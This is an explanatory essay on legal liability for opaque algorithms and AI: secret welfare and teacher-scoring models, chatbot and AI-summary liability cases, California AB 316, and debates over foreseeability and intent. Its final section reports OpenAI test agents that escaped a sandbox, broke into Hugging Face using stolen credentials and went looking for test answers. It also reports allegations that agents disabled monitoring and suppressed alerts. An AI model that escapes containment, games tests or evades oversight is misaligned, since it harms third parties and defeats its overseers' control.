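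Civil rights organisations sued, and the District Court of The Hague ruled in their favour in February 2020. The court accepted that fighting fraud is a legitimate aim, but held that the law behind SyRI was too opaque to justify the interference with private life, and so breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. People did not learn that the system had processed their data, and nobody outside government could check whether it singled out poor or immigrant families. The authorities had used it only in what they called problem districts.

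The organisations feared that SyRI relied on advanced machine learning. The government said it was a simple decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions. The judges said they could not tell who was right because the government had not shown them the model. If the government was right, it lost the case by withholding a model it could easily have explained. The government did not appeal, SyRI ended, and the public never saw the model.

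The program in the Spanish case, BOSCO, applies legal rules to decide who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government, found that BOSCO rejected some pensioners who were entitled to the discount, and in 2018 asked for the source code. The ministry refused, citing intellectual property and the risk that attackers would exploit weaknesses in the code. Two courts upheld the refusal.

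Spain's Supreme Court reversed the lower courts in September 2025 and ordered access to the code. Civio did not have to show that it had suffered an unfair decision, because it relied on the public's right of access to official information. The judges held that intellectual property does not automatically defeat that right and carries less weight when the state is the owner. They weighed the competing interests, much as EU judges require for trade secrets under the GDPR. They also thought that publishing code can improve security by encouraging officials to write it more carefully. Other applicants can now cite the ruling, but a private supplier would have a stronger objection to disclosure than the ministry did.

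### Winning without seeing the method

| Case | What stayed secret | Reason for secrecy | Main legal ground | Who won, and whether the method came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Loomis* | How COMPAS weighs its factors | Trade secret | Due process | The state; no |
| Houston | SAS's code and the data behind other scores | Trade secret | Due process | The teachers, by settlement; no |
| *K.W.* | The budget formula, later the interviewers' manual | Trade secret, then the publisher's policy | Due process | The participants; the formula did |
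| *Bridges* | Details of the training data | Commercial confidentiality | Equality duty | Bridges; no |
| SyRI | The risk model and its indicators | Fraudsters could adapt | Right to private life | The organisations; no |
| BOSCO | The source code | Intellectual property and security | Access to public information | Civio; the court ordered it |

Claimants succeeded in five of these six disputes, but in three of the five they never learned how the system worked. They didn't need to, because a judge can decide that a teacher had no fair chance to contest her score, or that a police force never checked for bias, without knowing what is in the code. This helps people who cannot afford experts and avoids a long fight over trade secrets. Claimants in private disputes usually don't have this option, because someone who sues a manufacturer has to prove what went wrong.

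The drawback is that any mistakes stay hidden. Houston's teachers still don't know whether SAS miscalculated, and a district that drops one secret product can buy another. Claimants who did get to examine the method found problems. In a dispute over home-care hours in Arkansas, court-ordered disclosure revealed that the state's algorithm ignored some medical conditions and gave people too few hours, according to Pi and colleagues. That evidence helped get the algorithm withdrawn, and the spreadsheets probably did the same in Idaho.

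Most of these systems were also simple. Idaho's formula consisted of addition and subtraction, BOSCO applies written rules, and SyRI was a decision tree, according to the Dutch government. EVAAS is more elaborate, but it is a statistical model that its makers understand. The agencies generally argued that they were not allowed to explain their methods, or that doing so would be unwise. They generally did not argue that nobody could explain the methods, which would have been implausible.

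An agency has the most control over disclosure before it signs a contract. Houston could not force SAS to show its code, and once Idaho had spent years preparing to use one assessment, the publisher could end the plan by withdrawing. Either could have asked beforehand what the supplier would let people see when they appealed. Smith's remedy is to drop the policy and let the supplier keep its secret, so the agency bears the consequences of not asking. That seems right, since a teacher has no say in which software her employer buys.

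### Secrecy in 43 disputes

Six well-known cases cannot show how often institutions resort to secrecy. Pi and colleagues assembled a larger set by searching a public database of AI incidents for words such as "lawsuit", "protest" and "petition", and adding cases from two earlier studies and from the news. This produced 87 candidates. They kept disputes in which identifiable people made specific demands of an identifiable institution, and stopped adding cases when new ones raised nothing new. The final 43 cases include Houston and *K.W.* but none of the other four disputes in the table.

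One researcher coded every case from news reports, official statements and legal documents, and two others each checked half. They disagreed about 12 cases, mostly because the checker had found further evidence, and settled these by discussion. The researchers sorted what institutions did under challenge into six kinds of response:

- denying responsibility, for example by blaming a customer or the AI itself
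- denying or playing down the harm
- restricting who may complain, when and where
- defending the algorithm as the better choice
- avoiding scrutiny through intentional opacity
- making small concessions and delaying the rest

The researchers coded 16 of their 43 cases as avoiding scrutiny. Some involve trade secrets, as in Houston and Idaho. Others have little to do with algorithms. In Peculiar, Missouri, for example, non-disclosure agreements prevented elected officials from telling residents about a planned data centre. The researchers always treat opacity as a choice somebody made, so their study cannot show how often institutions sincerely claim that a system is too complex to explain.

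The figure of 16 is rough. The study's text describes Arkansas officials trying to restrict complaints and offering piecemeal concessions, but its list of cases gives Arkansas neither code, so other entries may also be incomplete. Pi and colleagues acknowledge that they could study only disputes that became public. This limit matters especially for secrecy, because when secrecy fully succeeds, nobody knows there is anything to dispute. The 43 cases show that schools, welfare offices and police forces have all used the tactic, but they do not show what share of institutions use it.

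They advise claimants to argue about fair procedure and not let the institution confine the dispute to technical questions. They present *K.W.* as the model, saying that the plaintiffs turned to due process because the state's trade-secret claim blocked them from examining the formula. The court's orders suggest that the plaintiffs pursued both access to the formula and due process from the start. The March 2012 injunction that gave them access to the spreadsheets also required proper notices and hearings, and they used what they found in the formula to win the due process claim four years later.

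## The defence that the AI acted on its own

South Wales Police could not pass its equality duty to the company that supplied its software. Private companies have gone further and tried to pass responsibility to the software itself. Before a court asks whether a company was careless or its product defective, it has to decide whose act it is judging, which lawyers call attribution. If a shop assistant misleads a customer, the shop is liable, because the law generally holds employers responsible for what their employees do at work. If a price label is wrong, somebody at the shop printed it. A chatbot's sentence is harder to attribute, because no employee wrote it and nobody approved it.

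### A chatbot as a "separate legal entity"

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied for the refund in time. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused to pay.

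In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, rejected the airline's argument that it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the airline had not explained why and was "in effect" suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

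The famous phrase is therefore Rivers's summary of the argument, although Schneier and many others quote it as the airline's own words. The airline's actual argument was broader and even weaker. Companies are routinely liable for what their agents and employees tell customers, so it would have helped Moffatt if the chatbot had been Air Canada's agent.

Besides showing that Air Canada was responsible for the chatbot's answer, Moffatt had to prove that the airline had been careless, that relying on the chatbot was reasonable and that doing so had cost him money. Air Canada provided no evidence about how the chatbot worked. Rivers still found the airline careless, because the answer was wrong and the airline did not explain why a customer should have trusted one part of its website more than another. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and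 fees.

The tribunal's decision is weak authority because it does not bind other courts, Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) calls the decision an incremental step from older law on liability for pre-programmed tools, which seems about right.

A German appeal court has since reached a similar result. The chatbot of Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company, told people that the company's two managing directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a title neither doctor holds (Eckert, *Liability for AI*, 2026). A consumer association sued. In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party and treated its answers as the company's own conduct (DLA Piper, *The emerging common law of chatbots*, 2026). The ruling was not yet final in June, because the court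 had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court (CMS, *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH*, 2026).

### Google's answer about a publisher

Google had a better argument than either company, because a search engine mostly shows other people's pages. In January 2026 its search box suggested adding the word "Betrugsmasche" (scam) to the name of a Munich publishing house. Anyone who accepted the suggestion saw an AI Overview, the summary that Google places above its links. It began with "Yes", described how the publisher supposedly tricked customers into subscriptions, and advised them what to do. The system had confused the publisher with unrelated companies, and the summary cited a law firm's warning that did not mention the publisher.

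The publisher complained on 2 February, but a search eight days later produced much the same text. On 28 May the regional court LG München I (2026) granted the publisher and a subsidiary an interim injunction.

German law distinguishes between someone who directly violates another person's rights and someone who merely contributes to the violation. Courts normally put search engines in the second group, so they have to act only after someone reports an obvious violation. The judges put Google in the first group because they considered the summary Google's own statement. The system had written the text in its own words, under its own headings, and the text included claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google had introduced the AI and offered it to the public, and only Google could influence its algorithms.

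On this reasoning, the text was more clearly Google's because the system had invented claims. If the system had copied a false claim from one website, Google could at least have pointed to that website. The judges worried that the publisher would have nobody to sue if Google were not liable, since the owners of the linked pages had never made the false connection.

| Google's argument | The court's answer |
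|---|---|
| The summary only presents other people's content. | It made claims that none of the linked pages contained. |
| Search engines cannot check everything they show. | People can use the internet without AI summaries, and Google can compare a summary with the pages it draws on. |
| Users can follow the links and know not to trust AI blindly. | The summary reads as a complete answer, and the chance to check a statement does not excuse whoever made it. |
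| The disputed text no longer appears. | Google had not signed a binding promise, and its algorithms might produce the text again. |

The last answer to this defence is that unpredictability counts against the company. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) attributes the risk of repetition to the AI's "black box" character. The phrase is the law firm's, not the court's, but it is a fair description. A newspaper that deletes a false article knows that the false claim will not reappear by itself. In the court's view, Google could have removed the risk by promising to pay a penalty for any repetition, but a company that cannot fully control its system would risk having to pay.

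The judges held Google responsible for the opinion as if it were the author, but gave its freedom of expression less weight than a human author's because the opinion came from an algorithm and expressed nobody's conviction. These holdings are compatible if Google's liability depends on its control of the system, regardless of what anyone at Google believed about the publisher.

The publisher did not have to show that Google was careless, because an injunction of this kind does not require fault. German law generally does require fault for damages, and the ruling leaves open whether Google would owe any for a false summary that nobody had reported. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reports that Google said it would appeal.

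Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees German courts converging on treating a generative system's output as the company's own statement. He is right about the direction, but the courts agree less than he suggests. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* reports that a Frankfurt court accepted in 2025 that Google could be liable for a false summary, but dismissed the case because the summary, read in full, was not false. Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court decided for Google in a trademark case about summaries that listed cheaper imitations of branded perfumes. Those summaries kept to the search results and linked every statement to one, so the judges thought users would see them as search information and not as Google's own advertising. The legal test for trademark infringement differs from the one for defamation,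 but the Munich and Berlin courts both examined how far the text went beyond its sources.

Google told the Munich court that liability would make AI in search impossible, but offered no evidence. The cost could be large. Schneier calculates that an error rate of about 10%, over more than five trillion searches a year, comes to 16,000 wrong summaries a second. This assumes that every search produces a summary. Most mistakes harm no one, but he would make Google pay for those that do, because otherwise a company could escape liability for a bad summary by replacing its human writers with AI.

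### The supplier that was not the employer

A company can also say that it only supplied a tool and somebody else made the decision. Workday, whose software employers use to screen job applicants, is making a version of this argument in federal court in California. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs through its platform. According to Chang's *Algorithm as Agent* (2026), every employer rejected him, often within minutes and before anyone had opened his file. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

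The federal laws against job discrimination apply to employers, and Workday replied that it was not Mobley's employer. But those laws also count an employer's "agent" as an employer. In July 2024 the court let the case continue on the theory that Workday itself, not its software, was an agent. According to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, the court's reason was that Workday's customers had plausibly delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates.

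Akin notes that the court relied heavily on how much the software did automatically. A firm whose product rejects applicants before a human sees them may well take over part of hiring, whereas a firm that sells spreadsheets does not, even if a customer uses one to sort applicants by age. A supplier that stresses its product's autonomy therefore strengthens the case that it has taken over the employer's work.

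Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that the court partly wanted to avoid a loophole. Without the agent theory, an employer could say it never saw the application, and the supplier could say it never employed anyone. The CJEU closed much the same gap in SCHUFA by treating the credit agency's score as a decision.

In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed applicants over forty to join Mobley's age claim as a group. Workday had objected that its tools could affect applicants differently at each employer. It had told the court that its software was used to reject 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period, according to Proskauer's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage*. Akin's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim* explains that Workday can ask the judge to reconsider the grouping after the two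 sides exchange evidence.

The case was still at a preliminary stage in mid-2026. Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* sums up an order of 6 March 2026 as "not much, carry on". The court ruled on another motion to dismiss in June, and lawyers at Duane Morris stress that this was not a final ruling on the merits. On such a motion, a judge assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal claim. The court had therefore not decided whether the software disadvantages older applicants, or whether Workday was the employers' agent. Workday could still win on either point, for example by proving that its customers set the criteria and made the decisions themselves.

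### California bans the defence

California has barred Air Canada's argument by statute. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), usually called AB 316, has been in force since 1 January 2026 and covers lawsuits against anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. In these lawsuits, "it shall not be a defense" that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff", and the defendant may not argue that it did.

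*AB 316 (Krell)*, a June 2025 bill analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, says there were "no examples of defendants successfully utilizing" the defence that the AI acted on its own. The only attempt it cites is *Moffatt*, a Canadian case that the company lost. The Organization for Social Media Safety, which sponsored the bill, answered that the public should not have to wait decades while companies tried out new theories in court.

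TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. They accepted its aim but feared that courts would read it as barring any evidence about an AI system, including evidence on causation, the foreseeability of the harm and other people's share of the fault. In its analysis, the committee replied that defendants could still present such evidence. The bill did not say so at that stage, but the final law lets defendants raise "any other affirmative defense" and present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of "any other person or entity".

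Suppose a company's AI agent, a program that carries out computer tasks on its own, deletes a customer's files. The company cannot defend itself by saying that the agent decided to do it. It can still argue that it tested the agent thousands of times without seeing this behaviour, that the customer ignored a warning, or that the firm that built the underlying model hid a known fault. Unlike the banned defence, each of these arguments requires evidence about what a person or company did.

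The ban also prevents a defendant from asking the jury to assign part of the fault to the AI. California juries can divide fault among several parties by percentage, and a defendant's share can limit what it pays for pain and suffering. Even without the ban, a judge would probably have refused the request, since software is not a legal person.

AB 316 does little else for claimants. One of its supporters, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, told the committee that the bill would not make it easier for claimants to prove their case. The law firm Baker Botts points out that the bill does not create strict liability. The firm adds that the ban on this defence applies along the whole supply chain, so a business that uses a supplier's model cannot argue that the AI acted on its own, even if the business knew little about how the model works.

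The banned argument is hard to distinguish from the permitted ones. A defendant might argue that the agent's behaviour was so extraordinary that it broke the causal chain between the company's conduct and the harm. A judge could treat that as evidence about causation, which the law allows, or as the banned defence in technical terms. Baker Botts cites no decision that applies AB 316, and there seems to be no published one as of late 2026. However, California's trial courts rarely publish their rulings, so a judge may have struck out such a defence unnoticed. The first real test will probably come from a defendant who argues only that nobody could have foreseen what the system did, without mentioning autonomy.

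## Whether harm from an unpredictable system was foreseeable or intended

A company can accept that its AI's conduct counts as its own and still deny that it did anything wrong, by arguing that nobody could have known what the system would do. California's ban on blaming the AI still allows this argument. *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (Yavar Bathaee, 2018) gives the fullest academic version of it. Bathaee, a lawyer with a degree in computer science, thought that intent and causation, two of the most common ideas in American law, would fail when courts applied them to opaque models. He wanted courts to change the tests and was not writing to defend AI companies.

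### Tests that look for a human reason

To decide what someone intended or should have foreseen, a court relies on testimony, emails that show what people were planning, and judges' general experience of how people behave. Bathaee argues that a machine learning model offers no comparable evidence, because it may act on patterns that no human can perceive. In a deep neural network, thousands of neurons produce a decision together, and none handles a distinct part of it. The support vector machine, an older method, is simpler, but it sorts cases by geometric patterns in a space with too many dimensions for anyone to picture.

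If developers could not predict what a model would do, its behaviour is little evidence of what they wanted or expected. Bathaee concludes that claimants will rarely be able to satisfy five kinds of legal test.

| Bathaee's name for the test | What is in dispute | Example | Why he thinks it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect intent | Whether the defendant wanted a forbidden result | Market manipulation | The operator did not know what the model would do |
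| Basis intent | Whether the defendant had a good enough reason | A monopolist's refusal to deal with a rival | Nobody can state the model's reasons |
| Gatekeeping intent | Whether there was an intention to discriminate, without which the claim cannot proceed | Equal protection claims against the government | Nobody can show such an intention |
| Conduct-regulating causation | Whether the harm was reasonably foreseeable | Negligence | The developers could not foresee the model's effects |
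| Conduct-nexus causation | Whether the unlawful conduct is connected to this claimant's injury | Standing to sue a federal agency | Nobody can show that the model weighed something improperly |

Bathaee rejects two simple remedies, minimum transparency standards and strict liability. He argues that transparency standards might effectively ban whole classes of model, and that the cost of complying would keep small firms out of the market. He also argues that strict liability would achieve little, because a developer cannot take precautions against an injury it cannot foresee.

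He proposes instead that liability should vary with how transparent a system is and how closely people supervise it. If a model only advises a trader, the court should focus on what the trader intended or could foresee. If a firm lets the model trade by itself, the claimant should have an easier burden of proof, and the court should give more weight to the model's design, the limits the firm placed on it, the data it could access and how closely people monitored it.

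### What exactly has to be foreseeable

Bathaee's argument is weakest on negligence. To prove foreseeability, a claimant only has to show that the defendant could foresee the kind of harm that occurred, not the exact event. Bathaee quotes this rule from a standard torts treatise in a footnote, but still reasons that because developers cannot know what a model will do, nobody can prove that its harm was foreseeable.

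A British case from 1963, *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, shows how the rule works. Workmen left an open manhole surrounded by paraffin lamps, a boy knocked one in, and an explosion that nobody could have predicted burned him severely. He won because burns are what one would expect when a child plays with a paraffin lamp. The following year, in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*, a factory worker lost his case after a cover slipped into a vat of very hot liquid and an unknown chemical reaction made the liquid erupt shortly afterwards. The judges accepted that a splash was foreseeable but treated an eruption as something different.

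The result therefore depends on how broadly the judge describes the harm. Any harm is foreseeable if the description is as broad as "the AI might do something bad", and none is if it includes the precise steps the AI agent took. The natural description for the cancer software that missed a tumour in a brightly lit picture is "a missed tumour", which anyone who sells such software can foresee without knowing that lighting would be the cause.

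Developers can also often predict how frequently a system will fail when they can't predict which case it will fail in. American judges sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. It is careless to leave out a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm that it would prevent and L the size of the loss.

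Suppose an AI agent deletes the wrong files once in 10,000 tasks, and each mistake costs customers $2,000 on average. A company that runs a million tasks a month should expect about 100 of these mistakes, which cost its customers $200,000. If asking users to confirm deletions costs $50,000 a month and prevents nine in ten mistakes, it prevents $180,000 in losses, and the company is careless to leave it out. The company needs an error rate to work this out, but it does not need to know why the agent makes mistakes.

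Known unpredictability is a reason to take more care. The owner of a dog that bites without warning can't use the lack of warning as an excuse. Bathaee's argument still has some force when a system causes a kind of harm that nobody has seen in any similar system. For ordinary errors in diagnosis, lending or customer service, however, the court doesn't need to decide whether the defendant could have predicted the particular output. In either case, a claimant must still prove that the system caused her injury.

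### The choices behind the output

Daria Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency*, also criticises the policy papers behind the EU's AI laws for treating "autonomous", "unpredictable" and "black box" as facts about AI from which the legal problems followed. Such words suggest that nobody controls the risk. Kim prefers the term "AI-mediated" harm, because people chose the data, the objective, the software and the setting in which the system operates.

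In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider "electronic personality" for robots that make autonomous decisions. By 2020 Parliament had decided that this was unnecessary, reasoning that harm from AI nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with a system. Kim fears that courts may make a less obvious version of the same mistake by focusing on a machine's autonomy and overlooking the human conduct that contributed to the harm. She thinks the real difficulty is that this conduct is spread over many people and firms.

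Kim also describes the relation between a model's input and output as known and deterministic, but engineers who can write down every calculation in a large network still have to run it to find out what it will produce. Her argument about control is much stronger, because a developer that can't predict an agent's next step can still decide whether to give it internet access and who monitors it while it runs.

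In practice, Kim and Bathaee would have a court look at much the same evidence, including the limits that people set on the system and how they supervised it. Bathaee thinks courts need a new test to give that evidence its proper weight, but in ordinary negligence law it is already evidence of whether the defendant took reasonable care.

### The case for negligence

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale writes that most legal scholars who have written about AI liability would rather replace negligence than rely on it. Ramakrishnan defends negligence for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and AI agents. One model can write letters, find software flaws and advise patients, and a flexible standard of reasonable care can apply to each use. Negligence also allows a court to consider benefits that the developer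 does not collect. A company that had to pay for all the harm from a model, while most of the benefit went to other people, might hold back a model worth releasing.

He would change negligence law in two ways. First, he would extend the duty of care to cover purely financial or emotional harm when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to award damages for these kinds of harm. Second, he would add a "malfunction doctrine", borrowed from product liability. If a model does something closely analogous to a crime, or clearly falls short of the safety that people can legitimately expect, the claimant could take her case to a jury without further evidence of what the developer did wrong.

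The malfunction doctrine is a more modest answer to opacity than Bathaee's sliding scale, and probably a better one. The claimant wouldn't have to identify, from outside the company, which precaution the developer failed to take. The developer could still use records of its tests and decisions to show the jury that it had been careful, even if it couldn't explain the model.

But a careful developer owes nothing under negligence, however much harm remains. In the example of the deleted files, the confirmation step still leaves ten mistakes a month, and the ten customers affected bear their own losses. Donald Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot remove the risk that AI agents pose to outsiders.

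Strict liability would compensate the ten customers, and Bathaee's main objection to it is weak. An insurer can set a premium without knowing which house will burn down, and a company that pays for every mistake can likewise price in the risk or run fewer tasks. Bathaee mentions insurance in a footnote as a classic example of what strict liability encourages. His worry that large liabilities would favour rich companies is more serious, as is Ramakrishnan's point about benefits, but neither depends on the model being a black box.

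### Those who could foresee the harm

All of this assumes someone has measured how often the system fails. In *The Foreseeability Paradox* (2026), Sunayana Rane points out that the people best placed to measure this have the least incentive to do so.

She begins with a legal scholar's 1931 explanation that foreseeability rests on general experience, the hunches and common sense that let people anticipate what usually follows from an event. People predict one another fairly well because they share a biology and much of their upbringing. AI systems fail in ways that people do not, and users are more likely to rely on the wrong intuitions when a system talks like a person. A driver or a patient is therefore unlikely to foresee a harmful failure. The developer could discover it by testing, but testing costs money and may produce evidence against the developer.

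Suppose that two developers sell similar software to hospitals. One runs thousands of tests, finds that its software misses tumours in bright light, writes a report and decides to fix the fault in the next version. The other never tests for lighting. If both programs miss a tumour in bright light that month, the first patient's lawyer can show the jury a report proving that the company knew about the fault, but the second patient's lawyer has no such evidence.

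In principle, not running the test doesn't protect the second company, because a defendant is also liable for what it should have known. But the patient then has to prove that a reasonable developer would have run the test and that the test would have revealed the fault. Her expert can run it now if the same version of the software still exists and the company lets him use it. Otherwise, the two sides have to argue about what the test would have shown without any results.

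Rane proposes that courts and regulators presume that AI behaviour is less predictable than human behaviour and that AI should not be used where its decisions could seriously harm people. A developer could rebut this presumption by publishing an analysis of how its model behaves and by having independent testers try the model on a representative sample of its actual uses, with data and code that others can check. Using an approved model for a new purpose would require a new review.

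The presumption against AI in risky settings is broad enough to cover much of medicine and transport, including uses where the software makes fewer mistakes than the people it replaces. A narrower presumption, limited to missing tests, would be easier to accept. If a developer skipped a test that others in its field routinely run, a court could presume that the test would have revealed the danger unless the developer proved otherwise. The company that never tested for lighting would then be no better off than its rival.

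A court can only do this after someone has suffered harm, and it can't easily deal with a danger that no developer has thought to test for. Ramakrishnan also warns that liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, and calls relying on liability alone "in certain respects perverse." He and Rane both conclude that regulators must require testing in advance. If every developer has to run the tests and share the results, a careful developer no longer puts itself at a disadvantage by looking for risks.

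Lawmakers could also limit how claimants may use a developer's safety reports. American law does this for air accidents by barring the official investigators' findings on the cause from evidence in suits for damages. For AI, such a limit would seriously disadvantage injured people, since the developer's own report may be the only good evidence they can get.

### Knowledge, intent and the ten-bitcoin trades

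Bathaee's argument is much stronger for intent, which depends on what a particular person actually wanted or knew, than for foreseeability, which depends on what a reasonable person would have anticipated. The leading case on how to find a state of mind behind a computer's act is *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in February 2020. It concerned knowledge of another party's mistake rather than intent, but it raises the same difficulty.

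Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with software written largely by one of its directors, Maxime Boonen. In April 2017 an oversight by Quoine cut its platform off from outside market prices, and most of the orders on the exchange disappeared. When B2C2's software found too few orders to calculate a price, its fallback was to offer ether, a cryptocurrency, for about 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the market price of about 0.04. Quoine's platform, which was automatically closing out some customers' positions, bought ether for them at that price.

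Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine argued that the customers had traded under a mistake and that B2C2 must have known it. But no human at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened.

B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning that it always did the same thing in the same circumstances, and it did only what Boonen had programmed it to do. Four of the five judges therefore asked what Boonen knew between writing the program and the trades. They considered whether he had realised, or should have realised, that only a buyer who was making a mistake would accept such an offer, and whether he had meant to take advantage of that. They found that he had not, and B2C2 won its contract claim. Jonathan Mance, dissenting, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning the circumstances, and he considered it obvious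 that something had gone badly wrong.

Suppose that B2C2 had used a model trained on past trades to maximize profit, and that the model had arrived at the price of 10 bitcoin by itself. The majority's approach worked because Boonen had chosen the fallback price and could say why. The developer of the trained model would know its goal, its data and its test results, but could truthfully say that nobody had thought of that price. This would be true even if the model were deterministic, as many trained models are, and always gave the same output for the same input.

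Applied mechanically, the majority's test would then nearly always favour the owner of the model. A firm could more easily keep a windfall from software that nobody understands than from software that its programmer can read, which can't be right. The majority's test partly avoids this problem because it covers knowledge gained up to the moment of the contract. If staff had seen the model making absurd offers the week before and had left it running, their knowledge would count. For a price that nobody had seen before, Mance's approach seems better suited to trained models, since it does not depend on what the programmer foresaw.

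Neither approach helps when the law requires an actual purpose, as it does for some kinds of market manipulation. A trading model that a firm set up only to make a profit might learn to place large orders and then cancel them, which misleads other traders about demand. Unless someone noticed the pattern and let it continue, a prosecutor can't identify a person who intended to mislead anyone. The same problem arises under the new American rule on lending discrimination, which requires that a person intended the unequal treatment.

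Bathaee would let poor constraints and weak supervision count more heavily towards liability when a system acts alone. That is reasonable if the consequence is compensation, but harder to accept if it is a finding of fraud, because fraud, unlike carelessness, requires an intention to deceive. Lawmakers can instead make poor supervision a wrong in its own right. Financial regulators in Europe and the United States already require trading firms to keep controls on their automated systems, and a firm can break those rules without intending to mislead anyone.

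### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The tests measured the agents' hacking skill and were supposed to run in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the internet. An agent escaped by exploiting a software vulnerability, according to a letter from the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states. By OpenAI's account, reported by KQED, the models then reasoned that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to their test. OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to leave the sandbox or attack another company.

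OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. The company said the AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to reach Hugging Face's servers (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

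California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November. Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes foreseeability central. It alleges that the models "do not behave predictably", that OpenAI knew this, and that the attack was nevertheless "entirely foreseeable". The claims of unpredictability and foreseeability are consistent because a company that trains models to find new ways into computers can foresee that they might escape from its own systems, even though nobody at OpenAI could have listed in advance the steps that some 700 agents would take over two and a half days.

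The state makes its allegations "on information and belief", meaning it believes them but does not claim first-hand knowledge, and no court has tested them.

| Claim | Status | What it would show about July |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental models got past the controls that isolated them and into Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI acknowledged this in a report of 26 August | What happened, but not whether OpenAI should have expected it |
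| In the weeks before, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other parties' resources | Alleged | That this kind of harm had already begun |
| OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards when it experiments with its models | Alleged | That people made a choice that raised the risk |
| OpenAI has lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing | Alleged; the state attributes the figure to an admission by OpenAI | It depends on how many of the incidents came before the attack and whether OpenAI knew of them then |

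The allegation about the preceding weeks matters most. If agents had already escaped and OpenAI had the evidence in its logs, the company can hardly call the next escape a surprise. The figure of 80 is weaker evidence by itself, since OpenAI may have discovered many of those incidents only when it went back to look after July. Bonta also cites OpenAI's report in October that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. That report doesn't establish what OpenAI knew before this break-in, though it would count heavily against the company if there were another.

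OpenAI's best argument would resemble the one that succeeded in *Doughty*. OpenAI could concede that a stray agent reaching the internet was foreseeable, but argue that a coordinated attack by hundreds of agents on another company was a different kind of event. This will not persuade a judge who describes the harm as "agents trained to hack get out and hack someone", which seems the more natural description.

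### What California has to prove

California has sued under the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and for public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights that a whole community shares, rather than for negligence. Neither claim requires anyone at OpenAI to have intended the attack. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and constant oversight. A court would decide that claim by comparing the company's promises with its practices, so the models' inner workings would hardly matter.

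The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices. It also wants restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. A court might count violations differently, such as by the number of people misled, but the order is probably a greater threat to OpenAI than the penalties.

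Hugging Face could bring its own claim for its losses. Ramakrishnan lists models that developers use only internally as a gap in product liability, so negligence would be the more obvious route. His proposed changes would help Hugging Face's claim, since the harm was largely financial and the agents' actions would be a crime if a person did them.

As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have filed an answer in court. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit singles out OpenAI over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He said the company has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. According to Xinhua, OpenAI has also said it is building more isolated test environments and tightening internet access.

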